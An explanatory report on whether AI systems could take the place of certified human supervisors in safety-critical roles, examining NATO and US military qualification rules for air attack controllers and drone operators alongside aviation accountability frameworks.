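# Whether AI systems can substitute for certified human supervisors in safety-critical roles

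## What a certified supervisor does and what replacing one would mean

A certified supervisor is a person formally qualified to oversee a dangerous activity, who has the power to stop it and is accountable for it. Aviation, medicine and the armed forces all rely on certified supervisors. The rules typically require supervisors to pass a course and tests, stay in practice and hold permission from a named superior, and allow some authority to discipline them or withdraw that permission. Automated systems can now do part of this work, so regulators, employers and commanders have to decide whether to let a machine replace the person the rules require, given that nobody can sue a machine, demote it or strike it off a professional register.

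Close air support shows what a certified supervisor does. Aircraft attack an enemy near friendly troops, and a joint terminal attack controller (JTAC) tells the pilot where the target and the friendly troops are, then gives or withholds permission to release a weapon. Suppose a trainee is learning this job on a firing range with a live aircraft overhead. NATO's *Joint Terminal Attack Controller Program* (2018) requires an instructor to stand next to the trainee, able to take over the mission. The trainee reads out a grid reference with two digits swapped. The instructor notices, takes the radio and calls off the attack.

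A machine replacing the instructor would have to follow the radio traffic, the map and the ground at once, and detect the error in time to act. It would also have to leave the trainee alone when the trainee was merely slow, and grade fairly afterwards, since NATO examines its instructors on their grading and on whether the student understood the material. The pilot would have to obey the machine's instructions. If it also cleared the aircraft to attack, it would need the authority to do so. If the bomb fell in the wrong place, somebody would have to explain to an inquiry why the machine had not intervened.

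### Five functions

The instructor on the range does five things that a machine could take on separately: performing the task, watching someone else perform it, stopping it, authorising it, and answering for it afterwards.

Doing the task is the easiest part of the job to test a machine on, because human examiners already have a mark sheet. NATO considers a controller proficient if they can do every item "correctly, efficiently and repeatedly without assistance". The items include giving the pilot a complete and concise briefing, and issuing correct, timely clearances and aborts. Some items would be hard to apply to a machine, such as "thorough situational awareness", which an experienced controller can recognise in another person but an engineer would have to break into many smaller measurements.

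Supervising a task is a separate skill from performing it, though armed forces teach people to perform the task first. The U.S. Air Force's *Joint Terminal Attack Controller (JTAC) Training Program* (2023) restricts instructors to the kinds of attack they keep in practice themselves. That makes sense for people, who learn to recognize errors largely by making them. Machines need not develop the two skills in that order. A ground-proximity alarm monitors an aircraft's height but cannot fly it, and an autopilot can hold a course without monitoring the pilot.

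Far more people can stop an air attack than can start one. According to Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, any participant may call "abort" three times over the radio to make the attacking aircraft break off, unless the participants have agreed on a code instead. A machine that could only stop actions would therefore need much less trust than one that could start them, at least where a false alarm only wastes an attack run. But a false alarm may also cancel a strike that troops under fire badly need, and nobody can simply halt an aircraft in mid-air or a surgical operation halfway through.

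Authorising an action has little to do with skill as such. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Close Air Support* (2014), which sets out American doctrine, defines terminal attack control as the authority to control the attacking aircraft's manoeuvres and grant clearance for weapons release. A soldier who can guide a weapon in by holding a laser on the target with perfect accuracy still cannot clear the pilot to release it unless certified and qualified as a controller. Controllers work under the ground commander, who has ultimate authority under the doctrine for all supporting fire in the area. NATO examiners fail a controller who does not get the commander's clearance before the weapon leaves the aircraft.

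Finally, a certified supervisor answers for the result. The terms for this duty are easy to confuse. In *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a white paper for the standards body ASTM International, Blanks, Cook and colleagues define authority as the power to give orders or make decisions, responsibility as the duty to carry a task through, and accountability as the obligation to answer for an action. They don't cover legal liability, but full accountability needs something like it, because an accountable person must explain their conduct and faces discipline, damages or the loss of a licence if the explanation is not good enough.

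In civil aviation, one person can both authorise an action and answer for it while another carries it out. The "pilot flying" is whoever has the controls, and the "pilot in command" may be someone else in the cockpit. Blanks and colleagues point out that in an emergency requiring immediate action, only the pilot in command may decide to depart from the rules, and that pilot must account for the decision. They expect that automation could one day take over every duty of the pilot flying, but not necessarily those of the pilot in command.

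### How a person earns the role

Four words describe a person's standing in such a job, and everyday speech runs them together.

Certification is the formal finding that someone has completed the minimum training and tests. A certified person is qualified while they keep up the required practice and evaluations. Currency applies to individual tasks, and a person is current in a task if they have done it recently enough to meet that task's rule for doing it unsupervised. Authorisation is permission from a named superior or authority to carry out a particular activity.

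Even two closely allied organisations draw the lines differently. Take a controller who has gone too long without directing an attack at night. The U.S. Air Force regards this person as qualified but "non-current", whereas under NATO's wording the lapse costs the controller the qualification itself. In practice the results are close. Both let a controller whose other requirements are in order go on working alone by day, and both demand a supervisor at night. (The agreement behind the NATO standard, NATO's *Joint Terminal Attack Controller Program* (2016), gave way to a new edition on 28 February 2024, so the present wording may differ.)

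Authorisation is the most personal of the four. NATO's specimen letter of designation is addressed to an individual by rank, name and position, states the unit or mission they will support, and is signed by the officer who designates them. Both people are therefore on record before any incident occurs.

### Licence and product approval

A licence, or a military certification that works like one, applies to one person, and an authority can withdraw it without affecting that person's colleagues. NATO removes a controller's certification if the appropriate authority decides that the controller lacks the skill to continue. The U.S. Air Force also excludes people for reasons unrelated to how well they direct aircraft, such as dependence on drugs or alcohol, lack of a security clearance, or disciplinary action that leaves them unable to perform their duties. These exclusions concern whether a superior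 can rely on the person, and it is hard to say what would correspond to them in a machine's test report.

Product approval is an authority's finding that a machine meets a technical standard. Blanks and colleagues describe the process in United States aviation, where a manufacturer designs, builds and tests a product, and the regulator then approves its design and production, subject to any operating limits. The operator, which is the organisation that runs the flights, has to work out how the product fits its own flying, write the procedures and train the staff. The approval applies to a design and its stated conditions of use, and does not cover whether a particular operator should have launched on a particular night.

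The remedy for a careless controller is to remove that controller, but a software flaw is present in every copy, so the regulator must choose between grounding all of them and narrowing the conditions of use. The advantage of identical copies is that one correction can repair them all, whereas retraining one controller does not improve the others.

Currency requirements are also hard to apply to software. Software does not lose skill through lack of practice, but its surroundings change and its maker changes it, so the nearest equivalent is probably retesting after either kind of change. Blanks and colleagues treat part of this as an open problem. When an operator changes a procedure because of a safety concern, the aircraft's software has to be updated to match, and it is unclear how quickly the manufacturer can deliver the update.

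The tests for people also don't transfer neatly to AI systems. An airline pilot may have to pass an eyesight test within the past six months, and Blanks and colleagues ask how that requirement should apply to a system that does not depend on human sight. A regulator could drop the requirement or replace it with a standard for detecting other aircraft by any means. Replacing it looks better, but the regulator would have to work out what the eyesight test was for, and then do the same for every other licensing rule.

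A commercial flight currently needs both an approved aircraft and a licensed pilot, and each covers what the other does not. Blanks and colleagues distinguish design assurance, which seeks safety through the way people design and build a system, from operational safety assurance, which seeks it through procedures, training and the decisions of those who carry them out. As software takes over operational decisions, they expect parts of operational safety assurance to merge into design assurance. Approving a design would then require evidence that the software makes sound decisions in bad weather and heavy traffic, which regulators have so far entrusted largely to trained people.

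### Four kinds of substitution

Substitution means letting an automated system perform a function that a rule or established practice gives to a certified person. An autopilot is a slight substitution because it takes over only some of the steering, the pilot can switch it off, and the pilot in command stays accountable for the whole flight. Larger substitutions come in four kinds, and "a machine has replaced the supervisor" could refer to any of them.

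An AI system could fill the named role, with the rule still requiring an instructor or a pilot in command. It would then have to take on all five functions, and the obstacle is being answerable. The American aviation regulation that Blanks and colleagues cite counts companies, associations and government bodies as "persons" alongside individuals, but does not list machines. Blanks and colleagues conclude, a little cautiously, that automation cannot be accountable and that accountability must rest with a human being or an organisation of human beings. Contributors to their white paper include staff of Wing, which delivers goods by drone, and Wisk, which is developing pilotless air taxis. Both firms would gain from looser rules about pilots, which makes the conclusion more persuasive than it would be from a pilots' union.

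A regulator may instead abolish the role. Blanks and colleagues ask whether aircraft could reach a point at which no flight needs a pilot in command, because the operator exercises command beforehand by configuring the system. The operator might list the emergencies in which the aircraft may depart from the normal rules, and the regulator would approve the list. That could work for foreseen emergencies. But the role's functions remain after the role is abolished. For example, when troops need air support and no controller is available, the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the aircrew more of the responsibility for avoiding friendly fire and collateral damage. Removing a role therefore raises the question of who, if anyone, now performs each of the five functions.

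Another arrangement keeps the licensed person but has them supervise more machines. Blanks and colleagues foresee one person overseeing many aircraft at once and dealing only with what the automation cannot handle. A named, licensed person is still formally in charge, but they can give less attention to each aircraft and so are less likely to notice a fault and stop it in time. They could be held fully responsible for an event they had no realistic chance of seeing. The white paper leaves open how command should work when one pilot is responsible for more than one flight.

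Finally, responsibility may move from a licensed person to a company. Airlines often send their aircraft to outside firms for repair but remain accountable for making sure the work is done properly, and Blanks and colleagues reason that an operator should answer for its automation in much the same way. Air carriers already need a certificate of their own, for which they must show mature processes, training programmes and clear roles for their people. However, current American rules allow only the pilot in command, not the operator as an organisation, to break a rule in an emergency. Sanctions would also affect a company differently, because it can pay far larger damages than a pilot but has no career for a tribunal to end. Theories of responsibility disagree about how much that difference matters.

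These arrangements can be combined. A drone company would combine the last two if it put one licensed pilot in charge of twenty aircraft and agreed to pay every claim itself.

### Performance and accountability

Each kind of substitution raises two questions that need separate evidence: whether the machine performs the function as well as the certified person, and whether anyone is as fully accountable for the result as that person would have been.

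Researchers could test a machine's performance as a range instructor directly by letting trainees make mistakes in a simulator, counting how many the machine caught in time and how often it interrupted for no reason, and comparing the figures with those of real instructors. The result would depend on which instructors were used for comparison, since a machine might outperform a tired or absent instructor but not a fresh one. The test would also need to measure the right function, because directing aircraft well does not show that a system can supervise a beginner. Even an excellent score would not determine who had to face the inquiry after an accident. A law that made the manufacturer pay for every accident would settle who was responsible, but it would not improve the machine's performance.

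The two questions affect each other. A supervisor who could lose a licence may take more care for that reason, so some of the person's good performance might be lost if accountability were removed. Answering for a decision also depends on knowing what happened. Blanks and colleagues argue that an operator who is to be accountable for automated decisions needs some understanding of how the automation reaches them and how changing its settings alters its behaviour. Without that, the operator could still pay compensation but could not explain much.

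## What military qualification rules require of the person

Some of NATO's requirements for joint terminal attack controllers test how well a controller performs, and a machine could in principle take the same tests. The rest concern who the controller is and who vouches for them, and a machine could not meet those through good performance alone.

The rules allow allied forces to rely on one another's controllers. Under the 2018 standard, NATO members agree to recognise controllers certified and qualified to its requirements as able to perform terminal attack control. A Dutch pilot can then take clearance from a Polish controller they have never met. Such rules date back to at least NATO's *Minimum Qualifications for Forward Air Controllers* (1979), which used the older name for the job and set out how a controller could gain, keep and lose "combat ready" status.

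In the 2018 edition, NATO defines "certified" and "qualified" in terms of an "individual", and uses the same word to define the controller, the instructor and the evaluator.

### Earning certification

To be certified, a trainee must complete a nationally approved course, show proficiency in every task on NATO's list, carry out at least 12 successful practice attacks under instructors, and pass an evaluation.

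NATO calls each practice attack a "control". A control counts if at least one real or simulated aircraft attacks a target on the ground, whether or not it releases a weapon. It is successful if the controller follows NATO's close air support procedures and meets the ground commander's intent. At least six of the 12 controls must use real aircraft.

The 12 controls must also cover certain categories, such as night attacks, attacks by helicopter, and attacks in which the controller marks the target with a ground laser. The minimum numbers for all the categories add up to 23, so a trainee who does only 12 controls must count some of them towards more than one category. In NATO's sample logbook, one low-level night attack with an infrared pointer counts towards several.

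Three of the categories, explained in a U.S. Air Force manual, describe how closely the controller manages the attack. In a Type 1 control, the controller must see both the aircraft and the target before each attack. In a Type 2 control, the controller also clears attacks one at a time, but may be unable to see the aircraft or the target, or the aircrew may be unable to see the target before releasing the weapon. In a Type 3 control, the controller clears several attacks within one engagement, subject to stated restrictions. Type 3 therefore already lets a person authorize attacks in advance without approving each one. A machine working within limits set by a commander would take that idea further, although a trained aircrew still carries out each Type 3 attack.

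NATO normally requires an instructor to stand beside the trainee. It relaxes this rule for supporting subjects, which other experts may teach, but only in a classroom or a virtual environment. A machine tutor would fit most easily in these lessons, because a teaching error cannot immediately send a real bomb to the wrong place. Even here, though, NATO describes the expert as a "designated individual", which suggests a person.

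Instructors need at least a year's experience as qualified controllers, and evaluators need at least a year as qualified instructors. The officer who manages a country's evaluation programme must have spent at least a year as an evaluator. A controller who loses qualification also loses any instructor or evaluator qualification. Under these rules, a machine would need at least a year's experience as a qualified controller before it could become an instructor, however good it was at spotting trainees' mistakes.

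### Keeping the qualification

NATO requires certified controllers to have completed at least 12 successful controls in the previous 12 months, six of them with real aircraft, with no more than six months between controls. They must also meet a separate minimum for each category within a year. Controllers who are not native English speakers need an English certificate, with a higher level required for listening, speaking and reading than for writing.

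The controller must also pass a recurring evaluation with a practical and an academic part. The evaluation expires on the last day of the eighteenth month after the date it was taken. The evaluator grades the controller in up to 25 areas, as qualified, qualified with a need for more training, or unqualified. A controller graded unqualified in any area fails the whole evaluation. Safety is a critical area, in which even the middle grade means failure.

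The evaluator also gives an overall grade, which does not have to follow from the number of good and bad marks. An evaluator who passed a machine in every area would still have to judge whether its overall performance was good enough. NATO does not explain how to make that judgement, which is reasonable when experienced controllers are judging other controllers. An unexplained judgement would be a weak basis for approving software, because a manufacturer could not tell what it had to demonstrate.

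### A worked example: the lapsed laser control

Suppose a qualified controller passes an evaluation on 10 March 2025, and the evaluation stays valid until 30 September 2026. On 14 April 2025 the controller completes two laser controls, the minimum for a year, and then does no more laser work but keeps up everything else.

By 15 April 2026, the controller's laser controls are more than a year old. Under NATO's rules, the controller is then unqualified but can still work alone in the categories that have not expired.

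| Date | Task during training at home | Instructor needed? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April 2026 | Daytime attack using the ground laser | Yes |
| 20 April 2026 | Night attack without the laser | No |
| 20 April 2026 | Night attack using the ground laser | Yes, because the laser category has expired |
| 5 October 2026 | Any attack, if the controller has not passed a new evaluation | Yes, because the evaluation has expired |

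To regain the qualification in April, the controller must complete the two missing laser controls under an instructor's supervision. Only one of them can take place in a virtual simulator. If the controller stays unqualified for more than 24 months, in this case beyond mid-April 2028, NATO removes the certification and requires refresher training to regain it.

Marking a target with a laser is also on the task list, and NATO has a stricter rule for controllers who become unqualified by failing to complete a listed task. They need an instructor whenever they control live aircraft. However, NATO's own example of an expired laser control applies the milder rule, as the table does. A human programme manager can follow the example, but the drafters would need to settle which rule applies before software could decide who may work alone.

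The same controller would lapse sooner under U.S. Air Force rules, which require a laser control in each six-month period. Any qualified controller who is current in laser work could supervise, even without being an instructor. But once a controller has been non-current in any category for more than six months, they need supervision for every control, including night attacks without a laser. After 24 months, the controller must repeat all the tasks and minimum controls under an instructor. The certification itself is permanent unless the controller loses it for cause.

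Both systems therefore restrict a person task by task, at least for a while. Regulators could approve a machine the same way, perhaps for night attacks on fixed coordinates but not for attacks with a laser. The two systems also set different time limits for the same skill, which suggests that neither limit is based on a precise measurement of how quickly people forget.

### The commander's exception

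Only qualified controllers may direct attacks in support of NATO operations, so the controller in the example could not begin a deployment in May 2026. However, NATO allows the commander to consider a controller who was qualified on departure as still qualified, even if they cannot keep up all the requirements in theatre.

If the controller had deployed on 1 March 2026, while the laser controls were still valid, the commander could have let them keep working after 15 April, including with the laser. The controller would count as unqualified after returning home, and their own country would have to manage the retraining.

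The U.S. Air Force requires controllers to be qualified and current when they deploy, "without exception", but then considers them all current and waives the 18-month evaluation until the deployment ends. Commands can also class some short-notice assignments as "deployed in place", so a controller may get the waiver without leaving their base.

The exception shows that armed forces do not treat recent practice as indispensable, since they accept a controller whose record has expired when they need that controller and training is hard to arrange. Someone arguing for an automated controller could reasonably ask why a commander may accept a person who has missed a required test but not a machine that recently passed one.

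One answer is that the exception preserves a status the controller has already earned. A commander cannot use it to qualify a forward observer, who helps direct artillery but whom NATO does not consider qualified for terminal attack control. The commander is also judging a particular subordinate, whose work they may have seen every day, and can later explain the decision. The commander would have less evidence about software, unless somebody had tested it in similar conditions and given them the results.

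The U.S. Air Force similarly holds a named officer responsible for exceptions to medical advice. When a flight surgeon recommends that a controller not direct live aircraft, the unit commander may still authorise specified training after consulting the surgeon and assessing the risk. The commander must sign a record accepting that risk, and the record goes into the controller's training folder.

### What machines may already do

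Machines already do a good deal of a controller's training and work. NATO allows up to half of the minimum controls to be simulated, both for certification and for qualification. It distinguishes virtual simulation, in which a computer generates the aircraft and the surroundings, from simulation on a real range, where someone stands in for the aircraft. For example, in NATO's sample logbook, an instructor at a range in Poland stands in for two Rafale fighter jets.

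Simulation can meet only some of the qualification requirements. Some categories require real aircraft, including daytime attacks, attacks by fixed-wing aircraft and attacks with live or training munitions. No more than three simulated attacks on a real range can count towards yearly qualification. A simulated control also counts only if people qualified in close air support take part, and each country sets the detailed requirements for those people. A controller therefore could not build up a qualifying record by practising alone with a computer, even if the computer scored every attack correctly.

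The U.S. Air Force has similar limits. A controller may use a simulator for the six-monthly laser, night and Type 1 controls, but must do each one with a real aircraft at least once every 12 months. At least one attack every six months must involve the release of a weapon, which may be an inert or training round.

The Air Force also requires approval for simulators, and a person's qualification can depend on it. Some simulators have interim accreditation based on a self-assessment. If one of them later fails to meet the full criteria at a review held every three years, the people who trained on it lose their qualified status until they repeat the affected tasks on an approved simulator or in live training. This applies even to people who performed well, because the Air Force no longer trusts their simulator training as evidence that they can do the tasks.

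Controllers now rely on equipment for calculations they once did by hand. The U.S. Air Force expects them to locate a target to within 10 metres with targeting software, or within 50 to 80 metres at a distance of one kilometre with satellite positioning and a laser range finder. They must also show they can locate a target with only binoculars, a map and a compass. The manual does not give a reason, but batteries run out, satellite signals fail, and a controller who has only ever used the software might not notice a bad coordinate. NATO accepts an attack briefing sent as data instead of speech. A machine could already fill in and send much of that briefing, as long as a qualified controller remained in charge of the attack.

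### Skill is not always enough

Contractors are a useful comparison, because many have the same skills as serving controllers. NATO lets them work as instructors if national rules allow it, they earned their certification while serving in the armed forces, and they keep up their qualification. They may also be evaluators, but only serving military evaluators may evaluate contractors.

The U.S. Air Force also employs contractors to teach airmen to direct air strikes, but it prohibits them from controlling aircraft in support of combat operations, even if they are former controllers. The prohibition is based on a general rule that U.S. government contractors cannot perform "inherently governmental functions".

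The Air Force defines a joint terminal attack controller as a "service member", a status that carries duties and discipline and that a machine cannot hold. An AI system would therefore not meet the definition even if its manufacturer showed that it makes fewer errors than any controller in the Air Force. The Air Force office that issued the manual can grant waivers for people outside the list of those who may do the job. But the waiver covers "personnel", and applying it to a computer would require reading that word very broadly.

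The combat ban on contractors is a U.S. rule. NATO has no such ban, and its definition of the controller as an individual does not require that person to be in the armed forces. A country with different laws about government functions might therefore allow arrangements that the United States does not.

### The Marine Corps and small drones

Close air support has had rules for decades. Small attack drones have spread much faster, and the rules for their operators show what an armed force requires when it has to qualify people quickly. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Approved Training Requirements for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2025) followed a symposium on drone training held from 18 to 21 November that year. The Pentagon planned to start supplying the armed services with more than a billion dollars' worth of attack drones in March 2026, and the Marines needed many more people to fly them.

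The Marine Corps responded with six pilot courses and eight certifications, all for individual Marines. A basic operator may fly unarmed drones. An attack operator may use armed drones, and a payload specialist may arm them. A Marine needs both certifications to do both. An attack drone leader plans how a unit will use the drones and must be at least a sergeant. The other four certifications are for instructors and the people who train them.

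The U.S. Marine Corps's drone courses are short compared with the responsibility their graduates take on. The basic operator's course lasts ten training days, the attack operator's a further fifteen, and the leader's two. Before starting, a basic operator must complete an online module and 20 hours on an approved simulator, at least half of them wearing the goggles that show the view from the drone. A future attack instructor must be certified as both an attack operator and a payload specialist, and needs 100 hours on the simulator but only 25 hours of live flight.

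Only certified people may qualify others. Attack drone instructors may teach and certify basic operators, attack operators and leaders. Instructor trainers may also certify new instructors, but they must first teach an instructor course alongside an existing trainer who supervises them. The trainers who certify payload instructors must also be combat engineers or bomb disposal technicians by trade.

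This arrangement needs a first generation of instructors whom nobody was certified to teach. The U.S. Marine Corps deals with that by letting experienced Marines apply for certification on their existing record. The request goes through a senior officer in the Marine's chain of command, and the general who heads training makes the final decision. Regional training centres can also certify Marines against a performance checklist. An armed force that wanted to qualify a machine as a supervisor would face the same difficulty with the first one, and would probably start with a checklist backed by a general's approval.

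The Marine Corps message requires less supervision than the rules for air controllers. It does not set an expiry date for certifications or require an instructor to stand beside a trainee and be able to take over the drone. Operators must also follow a separate training manual and local range rules, which may fill those gaps. The courses were provisional when the message was issued, and formal versions of most were due by 1 July 2026, so the details may have changed since.

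The U.S. Marine Corps requires the same certification to fly a more automated basic drone as to fly one that the operator steers throughout. Its definition of a basic drone includes systems with "varying levels of autonomy". The Corps did not exempt the more automated models, although doing so would have eased its shortage of trained people.

### Which requirements a machine could meet

The table sorts the main requirements by whether a machine could satisfy them as written. "By analogy" means a regulator would have to write a different test that serves the same purpose.

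| Requirement | Could a machine meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 12 successful certification controls, six with real aircraft (NATO) | Yes | Evaluators could score its attacks against the same procedures |
| At least 80% in academic tests (NATO) | Yes | It can sit the same test, though a good score may be weaker evidence of what it will do on the range |
| 12 controls in 12 months, with no gap over six months (NATO) | By analogy | It could log the attacks, but retesting after a change in software or equipment would be more informative |
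| An evaluation that expires after 18 months (NATO) | By analogy | The practical test carries over, but the overall grade rests on one controller's judgement of another |
| Seeing the aircraft and the target in a Type 1 control (U.S. Air Force) | By analogy | Sensors could locate both, and a regulator would have to decide what counts as seeing |
| A certificate of English for non-native speakers (NATO) | By analogy | A test of understanding speech over a noisy radio would serve the purpose |
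| An instructor beside the trainee who can assume control (NATO) | By analogy | It would need the same view as the trainee, access to the radio, and pilots who obeyed it |
| Loss of certification after more than 24 months unqualified (NATO) | By analogy | An authority could withdraw approval, but from every copy at once |
| The commander's exception on deployment (NATO) | By analogy | A commander could accept an overdue retest, but would need evidence about the software |
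| A letter of designation addressed by rank, name and position (NATO) | Presupposes a person | Somebody could sign for the machine, and would then be the one to answer for it |
| Status as a service member, with a security clearance (U.S. Air Force) | Presupposes a person | The Air Force is deciding whom it can trust and discipline |
| No alcohol for 12 hours before controlling (U.S. Air Force) | Presupposes a person | The rule guards against a human weakness, and a machine would need checks for faults of its own |
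| The rank of sergeant or above for attack drone leaders (U.S. Marine Corps) | Presupposes a person | Rank carries authority over other Marines and a duty to superiors |

A machine could meet very few of the requirements exactly as written. This is limited evidence against substitution, because most of the difficulties lie in the middle group, where engineers and regulators could write new tests if they had enough reason to. The requirements that presuppose a person are harder to convert. The alcohol rule could be dropped, because a machine does not drink. But dropping the requirement for a letter of designation or military status would remove a link between the attack and someone whom a superior can question and punish, and no test of the machine would restore that link.

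### Silence about machines

The NATO standard makes no provision for an automated controller, instructor or evaluator. This omission neither permits nor expressly bans their use, and the standard's drafters probably never considered the possibility.

An older NATO standard on close air support required all individuals authorised to direct aircraft from a forward position to train and qualify under NATO's agreement, according to an extract published by GlobalSpec, an engineering reference site. Taken literally, the rule applies to every person who does the job but does not address machines. A lawyer could argue either that a machine is therefore exempt or that only qualified people may do the work.

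The second reading fits the 2018 standard better. NATO allows only qualified controllers to direct attacks in support of its operations, and it defines a controller as an individual, which ordinarily means a human being. Together, the rule and the definition come close to barring a machine from taking the controller's place on a NATO operation. They do not prevent a machine from advising a controller, checking coordinates or warning an instructor of a trainee's mistake.

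A country could still develop an automated controller and test it on its own ranges under its own laws. But the other members have agreed to recognise only certified and qualified individuals. To get allied aircraft to accept the machine's clearances, the country would have to persuade the other members to change the standard, or find allies willing to make a separate agreement.

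## What NATO standards require for armed unmanned aircraft

NATO sets standards for both unmanned aircraft systems (UAS) and their crews. A UAS consists of the aircraft, its ground station and the links between them. STANAG 4670, a NATO standardization agreement, covers crew training, with details in ATP-3.3.8.1. STANAG 4671 covers airworthiness, meaning whether the system is safe to fly. A country that follows both agreements can expect its allies to recognise its crews' qualifications and to approve its aircraft more quickly for flight in their airspace.

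Software that makes some of the crew's decisions, however, may fall between the two standards.

### From guidance to minimum requirements

The first edition of STANAG 4670 was NATO's *Recommended Guidance for the Training of Designated Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Operator (DUO)* (2009). The designated operator is the person in the control station with overall responsibility for the operation and safety of the system. NATO treats this person as equivalent to the pilot in command of a manned aircraft.

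The designated operator does not always need to know how to fly by hand. In 2009, some systems already had no manual controls and were operated by typing commands or clicking on a screen, and NATO advised against requiring manual flying skills for them. In NATO's example, an operator changing the heading of a manual system steers the aircraft, while the operator of an automated one enters a new flight plan, monitors the aircraft's response on the displays, and acts if something is wrong. The operator needed different training for automated systems but remained responsible for the flight.

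NATO also recommends a skill level for each of the operator's tasks. For most tasks, such as choosing a route or landing, the operator should need only a spot check of the finished work. Emergencies, including an unexpected loss of the control link, require the highest level, which means the operator must act quickly and accurately and be able to show others what to do. An operator of a highly automated aircraft may therefore spend most flights watching a screen but still need that level of skill when the automation fails.

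The task list groups judgement with airmanship and decision-making in one item, and NATO does not explain how to assess judgement. No task involves aiming or releasing a weapon, although NATO's definition of an unmanned aircraft includes those with lethal payloads. NATO did not intend the list to be complete and expected countries to adapt the training to each aircraft and mission. Countries were to certify operators through examinations and flight checks, and re-examine them periodically.

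NATO then revised the agreement several times. *Guidance for the Training of Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operators* (2014) put the detail in a separate publication. *Guidance for the Training of Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operators* (2016) kept the advice on manual control almost word for word. It also set out basic qualifications, and separate ones for missions flown with other services or allies.

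On 8 May 2019 NATO changed "guidance" in the title to "minimum training requirements" and added "pilots". The change may be smaller than it sounds, because the stated aim of the 2019 publication is still to establish a minimum set of training "guidelines" and skills.

### The draft Edition C

NATO has since drafted a third version of the training publication, Edition C, which bases training on the risk of the operation. *Introducing NATO's New UAS Training Methodology* (Haider, 2024) describes Edition C's three categories. Haider is a German officer at the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a military centre that advises NATO.

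The Open category is for low-risk flights, usually with a small drone that stays in the operator's sight, below 400 feet and away from crowded or restricted airspace. A platoon might use one to look over the next hill. Operators learn the basics of weather, safety, air law, navigation and the aircraft's systems, and must show they can handle the drone safely and respond to emergencies.

The Specific category covers moderate-risk flights, such as those out of sight, at higher altitudes or over more populated areas. Its operators also learn to plan missions and to recover an aircraft when communications or navigation fail. The Certified category covers large aircraft that fly long or high-altitude missions, often in international or controlled airspace. Its operators receive training comparable to that of manned-aircraft pilots.

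The draft assigns scores to the aircraft's weight, the class of airspace, whether the aircraft stays in sight, its weapons or other payload, and whether it carries passengers. The total determines the category, but some factors set a minimum category. A flight with passengers is always Certified, and an armed aircraft with a releasable payload heavier than 1 kg is at least Specific.

It is uncertain whether NATO has approved Edition C. By November 2024, one NATO working group had endorsed the draft, another was reviewing it, and Haider expected final approval in 2025. The bookseller Standards.ie still lists the 2019 edition of NATO's *Minimum Training Requirements for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operators and Pilots* as current, but booksellers' lists can be out of date, so this is only weak evidence that approval is late. The final categories may differ from those in the draft.

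### Operators and pilots

NATO uses "operator" for the person controlling the unmanned aircraft and "pilot" for someone trained and qualified to the same standard as the pilot of a manned aircraft. Haider explains that under European Union rules, the operator is the organisation or company that owns or rents the aircraft, and "pilot" does not indicate any particular level of qualification.

The difference could confuse a debate about accountability. In the sentence "The operator answers for the attack", "operator" means a named soldier under NATO's definition but a company or government body under the European one. Blanks and colleagues also use "operator" for the organisation in their white paper on civil aviation. A reader who combined their argument with NATO's standard could wrongly conclude that NATO had moved responsibility from the person to the organisation.

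### Two armed drones

Suppose a soldier flies a quadcopter within sight, at 200 feet over an empty field, and drops a 1.5 kg bomb from it. The bomb puts the flight in the Specific category, although everything else about it suggests the Open category. According to Haider, the soldier must then learn about flying beyond line of sight, even though this flight stays within it.

The 1 kg rule would no longer apply with an 800-gram grenade, and the flight could remain in the Open category if its total score were low enough. The grenade could still kill several people, so weight is only a rough measure of the harm a mistake could do. The U.S. Marine Corps has a separate certification for operators of armed drones, whatever the weight of the weapon. It is also unclear how the 1 kg rule would apply to a drone that explodes on hitting its target, because such a drone never releases its payload.

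Britain's Protector is an example of the large, long-endurance aircraft in the Certified category. According to the Royal Air Force's *UK Leads NATO Drone Knowledge-Sharing Initiative*, the aircraft first deployed on operations over the Middle East in November 2025. In March 2026, the RAF shared its experience of crew training and weapons with personnel from Canada, Denmark and Norway.

Under the draft, the crew of an armed unmanned aircraft would have to follow the instrument flight rules for manned aircraft and coordinate with air traffic control. They would also need to be skilled in tracking targets and using weapons, and be able to handle emergencies such as a lost link or a mechanical fault in flight.

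Suppose the makers of both aircraft install software that picks out likely targets and recommends which to attack. None of the factors Haider lists would change, because they do not include how much the aircraft does by itself. The quadcopter would stay in Specific and the large aircraft in Certified, although both crews' jobs would change. A country could add training on the new software, but the category alone would not require it.

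### What the airworthiness standard approves

NATO's *STANAG 4671* follows the European civil rules for light aeroplanes (CS-23) so closely that most of its sections keep the same paragraph numbers. NATO added sections on the control link and the ground station, which a light aeroplane does not have. The first edition was mainly for fixed-wing aircraft weighing 150 to 20,000 kg that regularly share airspace with other traffic, which suits large armed aircraft but leaves out quadcopters. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence lists separate airworthiness standards for light and for rotary-wing unmanned aircraft in its catalogue of NATO standards in force in August 2026.

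A national authority checks the design against the standard and issues a type certificate, a form of product approval. The authority can certify an armed aircraft if the weapons functions, when switched off, are separated well enough from the rest of the system. If using the weapons functions makes the aircraft less safe, the authority should restrict its operation or record the extra risk in the certificate.

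The safety targets mostly concern loss of control of the aircraft. NATO defines a "catastrophic" failure as one that could kill someone through uncontrolled flight or an uncontrolled crash, or that could kill a member of the crew or ground staff. This definition does not cover an aircraft that flies correctly but bombs the wrong house.

The first edition also excludes crew competence, training and licensing, the release of weapons, and systems for seeing and avoiding other aircraft, among other subjects. It excludes "non-deterministic flight" as well, in which nobody has set the flight profile in advance or the crew cannot predict what the aircraft will do. Later editions may have changed these exclusions.

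### The gap between the two standards

An unmanned aircraft might be following a truck believed to carry a weapon when the truck stops and two people get out and walk in different directions. A human operator then has to decide whom to follow and whether an attack is still justified. Examiners can question that operator about past decisions, set similar problems in a simulator and withhold certification if the answers are poor.

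If software chooses whom the aircraft follows, the crew standard still tests only the operator, who now has to monitor that choice. The first edition of the airworthiness standard excludes the software's behaviour if the crew cannot predict it. If the programmers had instead programmed the aircraft always to follow the driver, its behaviour would be predictable. The authority could then check that it followed the driver without crashing, but that check would not show whether the driver was the right person to follow.

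| Task | Does NATO test the person? | Does NATO test the machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the aircraft under control | Yes, in the 2009 task list | Yes, under the airworthiness standard |
| Avoiding other aircraft | Yes, in the 2009 task list | Not under the first edition of the airworthiness standard, but a separate standard now covers it |
| Responding to a lost control link | Yes, at the highest grade in 2009 | Partly, since the airworthiness standard provides for pre-programmed recovery |
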